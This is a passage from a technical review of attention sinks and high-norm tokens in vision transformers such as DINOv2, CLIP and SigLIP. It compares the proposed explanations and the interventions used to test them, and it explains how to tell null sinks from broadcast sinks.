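Unrelated photographs have little in common except the patch grid, so a spot that recurs in the same cell is suspicious. For each image $x$, let $S(x)$ be the set of the $k$ patches with the most attention. The Jaccard overlap between two images is

$$J(x, y) = \frac{|S(x) \cap S(y)|}{|S(x) \cup S(y)|}.$$

The overlap is 1 if the two sets of patches are identical. For two random sets of five patches from a grid of 256, it averages about 0.01. Li and colleagues used the same measure to follow sinks from one step of image generation to the next. They also computed how often each position was the strongest sink, which is easier to interpret when only one or two positions are involved.

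Healthy maps also overlap by more than chance, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. Mirroring the images helps distinguish these maps from collapsed ones. A spot that depends on image content should move to the mirrored cell, while one that depends on position should stay where it was. The main case that overlap fails to detect is a sink that lands on a different piece of background in every image. The overlap is then low, although each map is just as badly collapsed.

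### The discovery in DINOv2

Darcet and colleagues were the first to systematically describe high-norm tokens in vision transformers, in 2023. In the 40-layer DINOv2-g, these tokens separated from the other patches at around layer 15. They appeared only after about a third of training. Of the six model sizes the team compared, only the three largest (Large, Huge and giant) had them.

The team confirmed that the outliers were linked to plain background by comparing each patch with its four neighbours immediately after the first projection, before any attention had mixed them. The outliers were also more common near the border of the image. At some positions, more than 20% of tokens were high-norm, compared with an average of 2.37%. Part of this pattern came from a flaw in the original DINOv2 code, which shrank the grid of position embeddings from 16 × 16 to 7 × 7 during training without smoothing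 it first. This left vertical stripes in the map of outlier positions. With smoothing, the stripes disappeared, but the outliers were still more common near the border.

Model size does not fully explain the outliers, since Darcet and colleagues also saw them in the Base versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. A 2026 reassessment by Baxevanakis and colleagues, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs, weakened the link further. OpenCLIP-B had at least as many high-norm tokens as the much larger OpenCLIP-H, and DeiT3-S had them too. DINO, DINOv2-S and DINOv2-B had none.

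The tendency of outlier patches to lie on plain background was also present in most ordinary vision transformers. In DINOv2-g, outlier patches were about 2.5 times as likely as normal ones to lie in areas with little information, and DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B showed a similar pattern. The tendency was weaker or absent in hierarchical transformers, which merge patches into a coarser grid as depth increases. In Swin, a hierarchical model that restricts attention to local windows, high-norm tokens clustered on meaningful parts of the image. In PVTv2-b2, another hierarchical model, they had no clear relation to how much a patch resembled its neighbours, although the histogram of norms had two distinct peaks. These models have no class token, so Baxevanakis and colleagues drew their attention maps by averaging over all queries, which is equivalent to plotting $c_j/n$.

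### How the sink moves with depth

A diagnosis made at one layer can be wrong for another. Fesser and colleagues recorded which token received the most attention in each layer for each image. In DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, it was the class token at first and patch tokens in later layers. The same shift appeared in a giant model from the EVA family and, less clearly, in OpenAI's CLIP-L.

The handoff affects rollout and the last-layer map differently. While the class token is the sink, patches copy from it, and in rollout this moves weight into the class token's own entry, which the procedure drops. Once patches are the sinks, the class token's row can peak on them, and the peak then appears in both maps. *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers* reports that in a smaller CLIP model, the class token dominates at first, a few patches overtake it in the middle layers, and it dominates again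 at the end.

The post also gives the widest comparison of concentration ratios. Each figure below is the highest ratio found in any layer. DiT is a diffusion transformer, which generates images instead of classifying them.

| Model | Largest ratio $r$ | Growth in sink norms | Where the sinks are |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 292 | about 48× | fixed patches |
| CLIP | 110 | none | class token; in middle layers also patches that vary by image |
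| SigLIP | 353 | 5.6× | fixed patches |
| DiT | 3.7 | 1.17× | weak and temporary |

Norms again predict attention poorly, since SigLIP has the strongest sinks but its norms grow only modestly, while CLIP has no sinks and its norm reaches 110. The 110 is the norm of CLIP's class token, so it doesn't imply an equally bright spot on a heatmap.

The post gives the increase in norms in DINOv2 as 48, 52 and 407 times in different places, but 407 is the norm itself in one of its tables. Another table lists norms of 452 for the sinks and 15 for central patches, a ratio of about 31. The model appears to be DINOv2-B, in which Darcet, Baxevanakis and their colleagues found no outliers at the output. The large norms in the post come from layers 8 and 9, so both findings could be right if norms drop in the last block, as they do in DINOv2-L. Not every CLIP-style model has CLIP's flat norms. In OpenCLIP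 ViT-B/16, Jiang and colleagues saw patch norms jump after the MLP of layer 6, followed by strong attention from the class token.

DiT's low ratio doesn't extend to all diffusion transformers. If one token out of 256 has $r = 3.7$ and the others are equal, it receives about 1.4% of the attention. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that a token's share peaks at about 10%, in a middle layer, at positions that drift. Li and colleagues found that two newer models have recurring sinks in the corners of the image. In FLUX.1, the bottom-left patch was among the five strongest sinks in 18% of the heads.

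### Fixed or image-dependent positions

The blog post conflicts with earlier work on where DINOv2's sinks lie. It reports the same four patches in every image, but describes them inconsistently, as "corner" patches and as a 2 × 2 block at the top left. Darcet and colleagues found outliers on plain background, whose position varies between photographs, and Jiang and colleagues describe the locations as "seemingly random".

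The evidence for fixed positions is stronger in SigLIP. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a robotics project that used SigLIP as its camera encoder, traced misplaced attention to a few cells of the position embedding. One of these cells had a norm of 313, compared with an average of 22. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) found a SigLIP head that sends about a third of every patch's attention to a single patch.

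Both accounts may be partly right for DINOv2. Darcet and colleagues measured a border preference, which shows that position matters even when it doesn't decide the outcome, and they studied a much larger model than the post did. Baxevanakis and colleagues also noticed an outlier in the upper-left corner of DINOv2-L, in the norms of the keys at blocks 19 and 20. Because the results depend so much on the checkpoint and the layer, it is much better to measure $J$ on the model in use than to rely on a published location.

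The table below matches common combinations of measurements to a likely explanation and a next step.

| Symptom | Likely kind of collapse | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Large $c_j$ for the class token in early layers | Patches read heavily from the class token | Column sums of the patches in later layers |
| Large $A_{CC}$, low $T_5$ | Class token attends mostly to itself | Redraw the map with raw percentages |
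| High $T_5$ on background, low $J$ | Image-dependent sink patches | Norms at the input of the plotted layer |
| High $T_5$ on background, high $J$ | Sinks tied to position | Mirrored images; norms of the position embeddings |
| High norms, ordinary $T_5$ | High-norm tokens that spare the last-layer map | Rollout and maps from earlier layers |
| Rollout peaks where the last-layer map doesn't | Sink weight accumulated over layers | $r$ for each layer and head |
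| High $T_5$ on a small object | Possibly none | A test of faithfulness |

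## Why attention gathers on a few tokens

Researchers can measure attention sinks but have not fully explained them. Darcet and colleagues found that model size, training length and training method all affected the outliers, but could not determine which aspects of training produced them. Baxevanakis and colleagues still described the cause as an open question in March 2026.

Experiments now support four explanations, based on the softmax function, position embeddings, attention from patches to the class token, and training with a single label per image. Most of the experiments alter a network and record what happens to its sinks, which is better evidence than a correlation. However, the experiments use different models, and not all of them measure attention.

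### No way to attend to nothing

Softmax gives a head no direct way to leave a token unchanged, but the head can come close by placing nearly all its weight on a token with a very small value vector. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) argued that this behavior produces extreme activations and the accompanying sinks. They wanted to make networks more efficient by rounding their numbers to 8 bits, which works badly when a few activations are very large.

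In a ViT-S/16 trained on ImageNet, most of the extreme activations after layer 11 were on uninformative patches, such as those in the background. A head in layer 12 then gave most of its attention to the same patches. Their value vectors were clearly smaller than those of other patches.

The softmax formula shows why the activations become so large. Suppose a query's score for the sink exceeds its score for each of the other $n-1$ tokens by a gap $g$. The sink then receives

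$$A_{\text{sink}} = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + n - 1}.$$

With 197 tokens, a gap of 5.3 between the sink's attention score and the other tokens' scores gives the sink half of the attention, 9.9 gives it 99% and 12.2 gives it 99.9%. No finite gap gives it all of the attention, so training always favours a wider one. Layer normalisation rescales the tokens before the attention scores are computed, so the MLP in the preceding layer has to produce a very large output to keep the gap wide. Bondarenko and colleagues therefore expect outliers to grow the longer a network trains. That would fit DINOv2-g, where high-norm tokens appeared only after about a third of training.

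To test the idea, they trained the same model separately with two changes, each of which lets a head add almost nothing. One clips small attention weights to exactly zero, and the other multiplies each head's output by a learned gate. The largest activation fell from 359 to 74 with clipping and to 80 with the gate. Accuracy rose slightly, from 80.8% to 80.9% with clipping and to 81.0% with the gate.

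A control on BERT, a text model, narrows down the cause. Clipping attention weights at the bottom of the range, which allows exact zeros, cut the largest activation from 735 to 20, while clipping at the top, which allows weights of exactly one, left it nearly unchanged at 741. On OPT, another language model, clipping reduced the largest activation but also hurt the model's predictions, and Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for this. These figures measure activations rather than the attention a token receives, so they are only indirect evidence about sinks.

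Siméoni and colleagues tried a related change on a 7-billion-parameter model. They gave the attention layers a learned key and value that belong to no token, so that attention could go there when a query had no good match. This reduced the number of high-norm patches but did not eliminate them, which suggests that the lack of such a place for attention is not the only cause. The test is less conclusive than clipping, however, because every real token still gets a positive weight and the learned value need not be zero.

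Fesser and colleagues trained a ViT-Large with gates, which give heads another way to add nothing. Null sinks, which have value vectors near zero, fell from 0.25 per image to none, while broadcast sinks, which have ordinary value vectors, rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Forced attention can therefore account for the null sinks, but it can't be the main reason for the broadcast sinks.

It also doesn't determine which token becomes the sink, so something else must make one token a better match than the rest. Su and colleagues note that the sink tends to be one of the first tokens in language models and is often a redundant patch in vision transformers.

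### Position embeddings and key direction

In the DINOv2 model studied in *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers*, the position embeddings appear to cause attention to gather on a few tokens. The four patches that serve as sinks in every image have unusual embeddings. Their average cosine similarity to each other is 0.97, compared with 0.68 among the other patches, and their norms are 1.42 times as large. The experimenters swapped these embeddings with those of patches in the centre without moving the pixels.

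| | Attention received, corner | Attention received, centre | Norm, corner | Norm, centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 80.3 | 1.0 | 452 | 15 |
| Exchanged embeddings | 1.7 | 79.8 | 14 | 440 |

The attention sinks moved almost completely with the position embeddings, and setting all position embeddings to zero eliminated the sinks. The striped pattern of outlier positions in the original DINOv2 also suggests that sinks depend on position embeddings.

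The sinks remain after further training. Depth Anything V2, a depth-estimation model made by fine-tuning all of DINOv2's weights, has sinks in the same four places, although its largest concentration ratio is 200, compared with 292 in DINOv2.

According to the post, the embeddings give the four tokens similar directions. Image content then reduces this similarity from 0.88 at the first layer to 0.45 two layers later. Attention among the tokens raises it again to 0.93 by layer 8, where a single MLP increases their norms from about 8 to 407. Blocking attention at the sink positions in only the first four layers prevented 98% of that increase, so the early attention matters even though the norms are still small there.

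The same experimenters then separated the direction of the keys from their length. An attention score can be written as

$$\frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt d} = \frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert \cos\theta}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the query and the key. At layer 9, the sinks' keys were only 1.07 times as long as other keys, but their cosine with the queries was 0.81, against 0.08 for other tokens. Direction therefore makes a sink's score about ten times as large, while length adds 7%.

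Swapping the directions of the keys between sinks and other tokens transferred 99% of the attention, while swapping their lengths changed it by less than 2%. Making the vectors of ordinary tokens 50 times longer did not turn them into sinks either, because layer normalisation removes the extra length.

Jiang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in DINOv2-L. High norms appear at the MLP of layer 17, sinks follow soon after, and shifting the activations of a few MLP neurons to any chosen patch gives that patch both the high norm and the attention. But this intervention also changes the token's direction, because the huge output from those neurons outweighs the token's old content, whereas multiplying a vector by 50 changes only its length. The new direction remains after layer normalisation, so a large MLP output can probably create a sink even if length by itself attracts no attention.

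CLIP's main sink, the class token, has a different origin. The token starts from a learned vector, the class embedding, and setting that vector to zero removed 99% of the attention the token received. Removing the token's position embedding changed the attention by 0.5%. The class embedding doesn't explain why certain patches become sinks in CLIP's middle layers, at positions that vary between images.

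The post attributes SigLIP's fixed patch sinks to its lack of a class token, which would force the network to use patches instead. That can't be the full reason, because DINOv2 has a class token and still develops fixed patch sinks. Blocking attention to the sinks also affected the models differently, lowering the sinks' norms by 80% in DINOv2 but raising them by 355% in CLIP.

The swap experiment is strong evidence about the model it was run on. But position embeddings are the same for every image, so they can't by themselves explain the image-dependent outliers in the larger DINOv2 models.

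### Patches that read too much from the class token

Ma and colleagues found that patches that become sinks first attend unusually strongly to the class token. In DINOv2-L, this begins at layers 13 to 15. The patches' norms then rise sharply at about layer 17, and the class token starts to concentrate its own attention on them at layers 18 to 20. The order is the same in DINOv2-g and, less distinctly, in OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, where attention to the class token rises at layer 8 and the norms rise at about layer 10.

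One proposed explanation is a feedback loop. A background patch that takes in a lot of information from the class token comes to resemble it. The class token's query may then match that patch better than others, so the class token attends to the patch and gets back some of its own information.

A simplified model shows how the resemblance can build up. It has attention and skip connections but no MLPs, layer normalisation or learned projections, and it assumes that the class token keeps its direction and doubles in length at every layer:

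$$z_i^{\text{next}} = z_i + A_{iC}\, z_C + \sum_{j \in \text{patches}} A_{ij}\, z_j, \qquad z_C^{\text{next}} = 2 z_C .$$

Let $e_i = z_i - z_C$ be the difference between patch $i$ and the class token. Because the weights in each row sum to one, subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

$$e_i^{\text{next}} = e_i + \sum_{j \in \text{patches}} A_{ij}\, e_j .$$

If every patch gives the class token at least a share $\varepsilon$ of its attention, the remaining weights sum to at most $1-\varepsilon$. The largest difference can then grow by a factor of at most $2-\varepsilon$ per layer, while the class token's length doubles. The relative difference $\rho = \max_i \lVert e_i\rVert / \lVert z_C\rVert$ therefore shrinks:

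$$\rho^{\text{next}} \le \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\rho .$$

After five layers, at most a third of the original difference is left with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, and at most 77% with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In this model all patches converge on the class token, so the proposition doesn't explain why only a few become rogue. It also doesn't explain the sudden rise in norms. Ma and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and rely on an intervention to support the causal claim.

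They capped the attention that patches can give to the class token at a maximum $\Omega$, in every layer of the trained network. For each patch $i$, the new weights are

$$A'_{iC} = \min(A_{iC}, \Omega), \qquad A'_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{1 - A'_{iC}}{1 - A_{iC}} \quad (j \ne C).$$

The second formula spreads the excess over the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights, so the row still sums to one. For example, if a patch gave the class token 0.40 and the cap is 0.10, all its other weights grow by half. The class token's own row is not capped, so any change in what the class token attends to must come from changes in the tokens.

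For DINOv2-L, the results on 100 photographs were:

| Cap $\Omega$ | Norm, rogue patches | Norm, objects | Norm, other background | Class attention to rogue patches | To objects | To other background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 57 | 54 | 0.286 | 0.415 | 0.221 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 55 | 53 | 0.247 | 0.410 | 0.258 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 55 | 52 | 0.216 | 0.419 | 0.271 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 53 | 50 | 0.139 | 0.450 | 0.293 |
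| 0 | 124 | 51 | 49 | 0.115 | 0.450 | 0.301 |

As the cap tightens, the norms of the rogue patches fall and the class token attends to them less. The norms of other patches change little, so the cap isn't just shrinking every patch. This is good evidence that reading from the class token contributes to both symptoms in DINOv2-L.

The pathway isn't the only contributor, because the rogue patches still have more than twice the norm of the others when it is fully closed. Capping every layer also can't show whether the reading at layers 13 to 15 is what matters. The heatmap improves less than the fall from 0.286 to 0.115 suggests, because objects gain only 0.035 of the class token's attention, while ordinary background gains 0.080.

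The effect is stronger in DINOv2-g. Closing the pathway lowered the norm of rogue patches from 478 to 53, close to that of ordinary patches, and cut the class token's attention to rogue patches from 9.3% to 0.4%. In OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, the norm fell only from 109 to 89, and the attention share, already tiny, fell from 0.89% to 0.79%. Something other than this pathway must therefore produce most of OpenCLIP's high norms, at least once the network has been trained. Ma and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how the models were trained.

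### Lazy aggregation

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) trace the problem to the training task. A label such as "bird" applies to the whole image and doesn't indicate which patches show the bird. Most photographs contain many background patches, and global attention lets information about the bird spread into them. The class token can then collect that information from the background, and nothing in the training objective discourages this. Shi, Yu and Yang call this behaviour lazy aggregation.

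Their measure is the Patch Score, the cosine similarity between a patch's output vector and the class token's:

$$S_i = \frac{z_i \cdot z_C}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_C\rVert}.$$

The Patch Score measures a patch's similarity to the class token, not the attention it receives. It uses no queries or keys, and a patch can resemble the class token without receiving any attention from it in the last layer. Shi and colleagues summarise the scores with Point-in-Box, the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the box drawn around the labelled object. They use only ImageNet photographs with one annotated object. Large boxes make a hit more likely by chance, so comparisons between models on the same images are more informative than any single value.

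For convolutional networks, which have no class token, they use the average of all the output features in its place.

| Training | Convolutional network | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| DINO | 71.1 | 45.3 | – |
| OpenCLIP | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

Registers removed the high norms in both models where the team tested them, but Point-in-Box fell slightly. DINO's attention maps have no peaks, yet its most class-like patch lies outside the object's box in more than half of the images. Point-in-Box therefore detects a different defect from the bright spots in attention maps.

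Shi and colleagues tested whether the high-scoring patches matter by masking them in the input image of a supervised ViT-B/16 and classifying the image again. Accuracy did not fall even with more than half the patches masked, and at best it rose by 1.2 percentage points. Masking the lowest-scoring 70% of patches instead lowered accuracy by up to 60 points. The pixels under the high-scoring patches are therefore mostly unnecessary for classification, which makes sense if they are background.

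The probe is weaker evidence that the class token relies on information stored in those patches, because the network may have spread the same information to other patches once the pixels were removed.

One of two further tests that changed the training increased the patch width from 16 to 28 pixels. This reduced the proportion of background tokens by about 10% and raised Point-in-Box from 44 to 52, but accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. Larger patches also make the location measure coarser, so this result is hard to interpret.

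The other test limited attention to small windows of the image in a ViT-Small:

| Layers with windowed attention | Accuracy | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 50.1 |
| 4 | 71.7% | 52.1 |
| All | 63.9% | 59.8 |

Windows in four layers bring a small improvement with little loss of accuracy. The larger improvement comes with a drop of more than eight points in accuracy, and a weaker classifier may differ in many other ways. Both tests are consistent with the idea that long-range attention carries object information into the background, but they don't isolate that effect.

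The team's repair gives better evidence. Restricting which patches feed the class token raised Point-in-Box to 55.1 in the supervised model and removed the high norms, which suggests the norms can result from how the class token gathers information.

### Where the explanations conflict

Some of the apparent disagreements about timing arise because the studies track different things. Ma and colleagues follow a trained network from layer to layer, while Shi and colleagues follow a network during training, where Point-in-Box stays between about 42 and 44 from the start as accuracy climbs. Lazy aggregation could therefore establish the pattern early in training, and reading from the class token could be one of the ways the finished network produces it. High norms, which appear much later in training in DINOv2-g, would then be a late effect of this pattern.

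Other differences between findings come from different measurements. In the smaller DINOv2 model, attention to the sinks builds up before the norms rise, while in DINOv2-L it seems to follow them. The result for the smaller model includes attention from all tokens, but Ma and colleagues plot only attention from the class token for DINOv2-L. Patches could be attending to a sink several layers before the class token does.

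The conflict between the softmax explanation and the class-token explanation is harder to resolve. If softmax forces heads to place surplus attention somewhere, restricting attention to the class token should send more of it to patch sinks, especially since the capping formula scales up the patches' attention to other patches. Yet rogue patches became weaker in every model Ma and colleagues tested. This counts against the softmax explanation for those patches, but not decisively, because a network with fixed weights can't learn to use a new sink.

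Reading the class token can't explain sinks in every model either. SigLIP, Swin and PVT have no class token, yet SigLIP has strong sinks and the other two have high-norm tokens.

Training a model from scratch with patch-to-class attention blocked throughout would separate the explanations better than any experiment so far. Each would lead to a different expectation, although more than one of these results could occur together:

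| Result of the training run | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| No patch sinks or high norms form | Patches read too much from the class token |
| Patch sinks with small value vectors form, and disappear if a second run adds gates | Heads have no way to attend to nothing |
| Sinks form in the same cells in every image and move when the embeddings are exchanged | Position embeddings |
| Attention maps are clean, but the highest Patch Score still falls on background | Lazy aggregation through attention between patches |

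Ma and colleagues left this experiment for future work because of the resources it would take. They point to CaiT, an older supervised model that similarly separates patches from the class token, but nobody had examined it for rogue patches. Measuring its column sums and norms would be a first step that needs little compute.

A small or short training run of DINOv2 would not show whether the block prevents high-norm tokens, because they might not appear even without it. DeiT3-S would be a more practical choice, since it is small and does develop them. The test would also require a second copy trained without the block for comparison.

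## Whether a sink carries information

The meaning of a sink on a heatmap depends on its value vector. The weight on a null sink is noise. The weight on a broadcast sink marks a real contribution to the class token, but the information may come from another part of the image. If a sink on a patch of sky passes on information about a bird elsewhere in the image, the heatmap correctly shows which token the information came through, but it highlights the sky instead of the bird.

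The difference also matters for repairing the map by deleting the sink and rescaling the rest. In the four-token example, S took 62.5% of the map, O 25% and B 12.5%. If S has a value of zero and the values of O and B are equally long, the rescaled map correctly shows O contributing two thirds of what the class token receives from the patches. If the value of S is as long as the others, the rescaled map leaves out the largest contribution.

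### Telling null sinks from broadcast sinks

Fesser and colleagues prove that a head can't put nearly all its attention on one token and still add nothing, unless that token's value is near zero. Suppose each token $i$ in some group gives the sink $s$ at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention, and the head's output for each has a length of at most $\delta$. With $V_{\max}$ the length of the longest value vector, the output splits into the sink's part and a small remainder:

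$$o_i = A_{is}\, v_s + r_i, \qquad \lVert r_i\rVert \le \varepsilon V_{\max}.$$

Since $A_{is}$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$, it follows that

$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

If the output is exactly zero and the sink gets 99% of the attention, the sink's value vector can be at most about 1% as long as the longest value vector. At 90% the limit is about 11%. At 50% the limit is $V_{\max}$, the length of the longest value vector, so the lemma no longer restricts the sink's length, because the other tokens could cancel its contribution. Fesser and colleagues use 50% as their threshold when they count sinks in real models, so the length of a sink's value vector has to be measured in those models, not inferred from the attention.

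A broadcast sink has a different signature. If every token gives nearly all its attention to $s$ and $v_s$ is not small, every token receives almost the same vector, scaled by its own weight. The matrix of outputs $O$ is then close to the product of one column (the weights) and one row (the value), which is a matrix of rank one. The stable rank measures how close it comes:

$$\mathrm{sr}(O) = \frac{\lVert O\rVert_F^2}{\lVert O\rVert_2^2}.$$

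The numerator is the sum of the squared singular values of $O$, and the denominator is the largest squared singular value. The ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix and grows as the updates become more varied.

Fesser and colleagues divide the length of the sink's value vector by the average length of the other value vectors in the same head. They call a sink null if this ratio is at most 0.2 and broadcast if it is at least 0.5, and leave anything in between unlabelled. The counts depend heavily on how strictly one defines a sink. In the ViT-Large they trained without gates, the number of null sinks per image fell from 0.25 to 0.02 when every token, rather than 90% of them, had to give the sink half its attention.

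### Two toy tasks

A small value or a rank-one update is only correlational evidence unless someone intervenes on it. Fesser and colleagues therefore trained small networks on random vectors, with one task for each kind of sink.

In the null task, a single attention head had to update some of 32 tokens and leave the rest unchanged. Token 0 had no task, so the head could use it as a place to put attention. After training, the tokens that needed no update gave token 0 99.3% of their attention, while those that needed one gave it 1.2%. Token 0's value vector was 125 times shorter than an ordinary token's.

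In the broadcast task, a two-layer network had to find the token with the largest component along a fixed direction and add a rotated copy of it to every token. The position of this source token varied between examples. Both layers learned to put more than 90% of their attention on the source, on average.

The table gives the mean squared error on each task after different changes to the sink. The changes to the value do not affect the attention weights.

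| Change to the sink | Null task | Broadcast task, layer 1 | Broadcast task, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Value set to zero | 0.019 | 4.365 | 3.073 |
| Sink value from another example | 0.019 | 0.102 | 1.949 |
| Ordinary value from another example | 0.500 | 0.255 | 2.013 |
| Attention moved to the other tokens | 0.144 | 0.589 | 2.269 |

The null sink behaves as the lemma suggests. Zeroing or exchanging its value does not hurt the model's performance, but replacing it with an ordinary value hurts performance badly, so the attention weights could have transmitted information.

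In layer 2 of the broadcast network, swapping in a sink value from another example raises the error because the network then broadcasts that example's content. Measured against the correct output for the other example's source, the error fell from 1.914 to 0.230 with the swap. Using an ordinary value from the other example instead gave an error of 2.123. The layer 2 sink therefore carries the specific content that the task requires.

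Zeroing the sink in layer 1 does more damage than anything else in the table, yet replacing its value with another example's has little effect. The network depends on having a value at that position, but almost nothing it uses there differs between examples. Zeroing alone would therefore have wrongly identified layer 1 as the main carrier of the content.

### Both kinds in one model

In DINOv2-g, Fesser and colleagues found two clusters of sinks, null and broadcast. The null sinks lie mostly in the early and middle layers and have values less than a fifth of the usual length. The broadcast sinks lie in deeper layers and combine values of ordinary length with updates of nearly rank one. A last-layer map of this model is therefore more likely to show broadcast sinks, while rollout also includes null sinks from earlier layers. OpenAI's CLIP-L and the version of DINOv2-g with registers also have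 both kinds. In the version with registers, the registers take over most of the sinks, and most of these register sinks are null.

The team then repeated the interventions in pretrained models and measured how much the final patch features changed. Null sinks passed the same test as in the toy task. For broadcast sinks, zeroing the value or removing the attention changed the features substantially. But replacing the value with the head's average sink value, or with a sink value from another photograph, changed them much less than inserting an ordinary value did.

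This complicates the idea of a broadcast sink as a route for information about the image. In the heads that the team tested, the sink adds a vector that the network needs but that is much the same for every photograph. Such a sink works like a bias, a constant that a layer adds whatever its input. The combination of two interventions separates the possibilities:

| Zeroing the value | Substituting the average sink value | What the weight on the map reflects |
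|---|---|---|
| Little change | Little change | Almost nothing moves |
| Large change | Little change | A contribution that is nearly the same for every image |
| Large change | Large change | Information about this image, possibly from elsewhere in it |

Only the last row supports the idea that information about the bird passes through a bright patch of sky. But these tests measured patch features, and the class token might depend on the sinks differently.

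A sink's value vector may have some effect even when it is small. In language models, *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that the small value vectors of sinks point systematically away from those of meaningful tokens. Setting the first token's value to zero in Llama-8B shifted the output of low-output heads towards the directions of meaningful tokens, apparently because the sink had been cancelling weak leftover attention. There is little sign of this in the vision models that Fesser and colleagues tested, where zeroing the null sinks changed little.

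### Probing high-norm tokens

Darcet and colleagues asked in 2023 what high-norm tokens contain, before anyone had distinguished null from broadcast sinks. They used linear probes, which are linear models trained to predict some property from a token's vector. If a probe succeeds, the vector holds that information in an easily readable form. They worked with DINOv2-g, where high-norm tokens and peaks in the attention map nearly coincide, as Baxevanakis and colleagues later confirmed.

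For the classification probes, they picked one token per image at random, either ordinary or high-norm, and trained a classifier on it alone.

| Probe | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the grid, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Average distance from the true position | 0.79 | 5.09 | – |
| Error in reconstructing the patch's pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
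| ImageNet class, accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft model, accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Car model, accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

A high-norm token holds less information about its own patch than an ordinary patch token does, and more about the whole image. A classifier trained on a single high-norm token is slightly more accurate than one trained on an ordinary token on ImageNet, and far more accurate on aircraft and cars, where it comes within nine points of the class token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and use them to "store, process and retrieve" global information.

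If that is right, a peak on the sky is an informative broadcast sink. But a probe only shows that information is present, not that the network uses it.

### Are high-norm tokens the same in every image?

In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the same model. They compared the directions of high-norm tokens in 500 photographs. The average angle between two of these tokens in the same image was 3.1 degrees, compared with 72.8 degrees for patch tokens in general. When they averaged the high-norm tokens in each image, the average angle between images was 5.5 degrees. They inferred that these tokens contain essentially no local or global information about the input.

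They could also predict the direction from the network's weights, without an image. They approximated each layer by a matrix, as if the network had only one token to process, and multiplied the matrices together. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by matrices tends to pull it towards one dominant direction, wherever it started. From about layer 20 onwards, the predicted direction was very close to the one observed when the network processed photographs.

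High-norm tokens separated by an angle of only 5.5 degrees could still carry plenty of information about the image, because the vectors are so long. Their average length was 434, against 57.6 for the other tokens. Two vectors of length 434 at that angle differ by a vector of length 42, nearly three quarters of the average length of an ordinary token.

*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) explains how the network could access the information in a sink. In the second-to-last layer of DINOv2-g, the register with the highest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, so it too looked independent of the image. But a few very large components accounted for almost all of that similarity, and layer normalisation shrinks them before attention uses the token.

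Layer normalisation multiplies each component of a vector by its own learned weight, and these weights can shrink the outlying components more than the rest. Dividing the whole vector by a single number can't do this, since it leaves the direction unchanged. As an invented example, suppose two images produce the vectors $(100, 3, 0)$ and $(100, 0, 3)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.9991. If the learned weight for the first component is 0.01 and the other weights are 1, the vectors become $(1, 3, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 3)$, and their similarity falls to 0.1. The projections that produce keys and values can also give the large components little or no weight, as can a linear probe.

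On this account, a high-norm token consists of a large constant part and a smaller part that varies with the image. Both sets of results can be correct, because cosine similarity measures the constant part and the probes of Darcet and colleagues measure the varying part. But Wang and colleagues inferred too much from the cosine similarities. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) suggests that the varying part, at least in registers, may contain smooth properties of the whole scene, such as colour tone, lighting and coarse layout.

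More recent support for image-independence comes from CLIP. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, studied vision-language models that take their image tokens from a CLIP encoder. The average high-norm token of one image had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to that of any other. This result is open to the same objection as before, but their other test avoids it. When they removed these tokens from the input of LLaVA-1.5, its average score went from 52.7 to 52.8. This shows that the language model can do without them, but not whether CLIP itself can. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) disputes even the narrower conclusion about the language model, reporting that sinks passed on from the vision encoder play a crucial role in such models.

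### Zeroing a token and substituting its mean

Testing whether a network uses what a sink contains requires changing the sink, most simply by setting its vector to zero. In the CLIP model studied in *Anatomy of Attention Sinks in Vision Transformers*, the class token's final-layer attention to the patch sinks is 56.5 times its attention to regular patches, so the sinks would dominate a heatmap. Zeroing two, four or eight of them left classification accuracy between 54.00% and 54.69%, compared with 54.19% for the intact model.

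This is strong evidence that the model does not need these patches to classify an image, because zeroing them is a harsh test and classification held up. It does not establish the post's stronger conclusion that the patches carry no semantic information. Another patch may also have taken over the role of each deleted sink, as happened when *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* masked sinks in a larger CLIP model.

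A drop in accuracy after zeroing is much harder to interpret. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) compares zeroing the four registers with three milder replacements: each register's average over 5,000 images, random noise with the same mean and variance, and the registers of other images in the batch. The table shows classification accuracy and a standard overlap score for segmentation, both in percent, for the small models.

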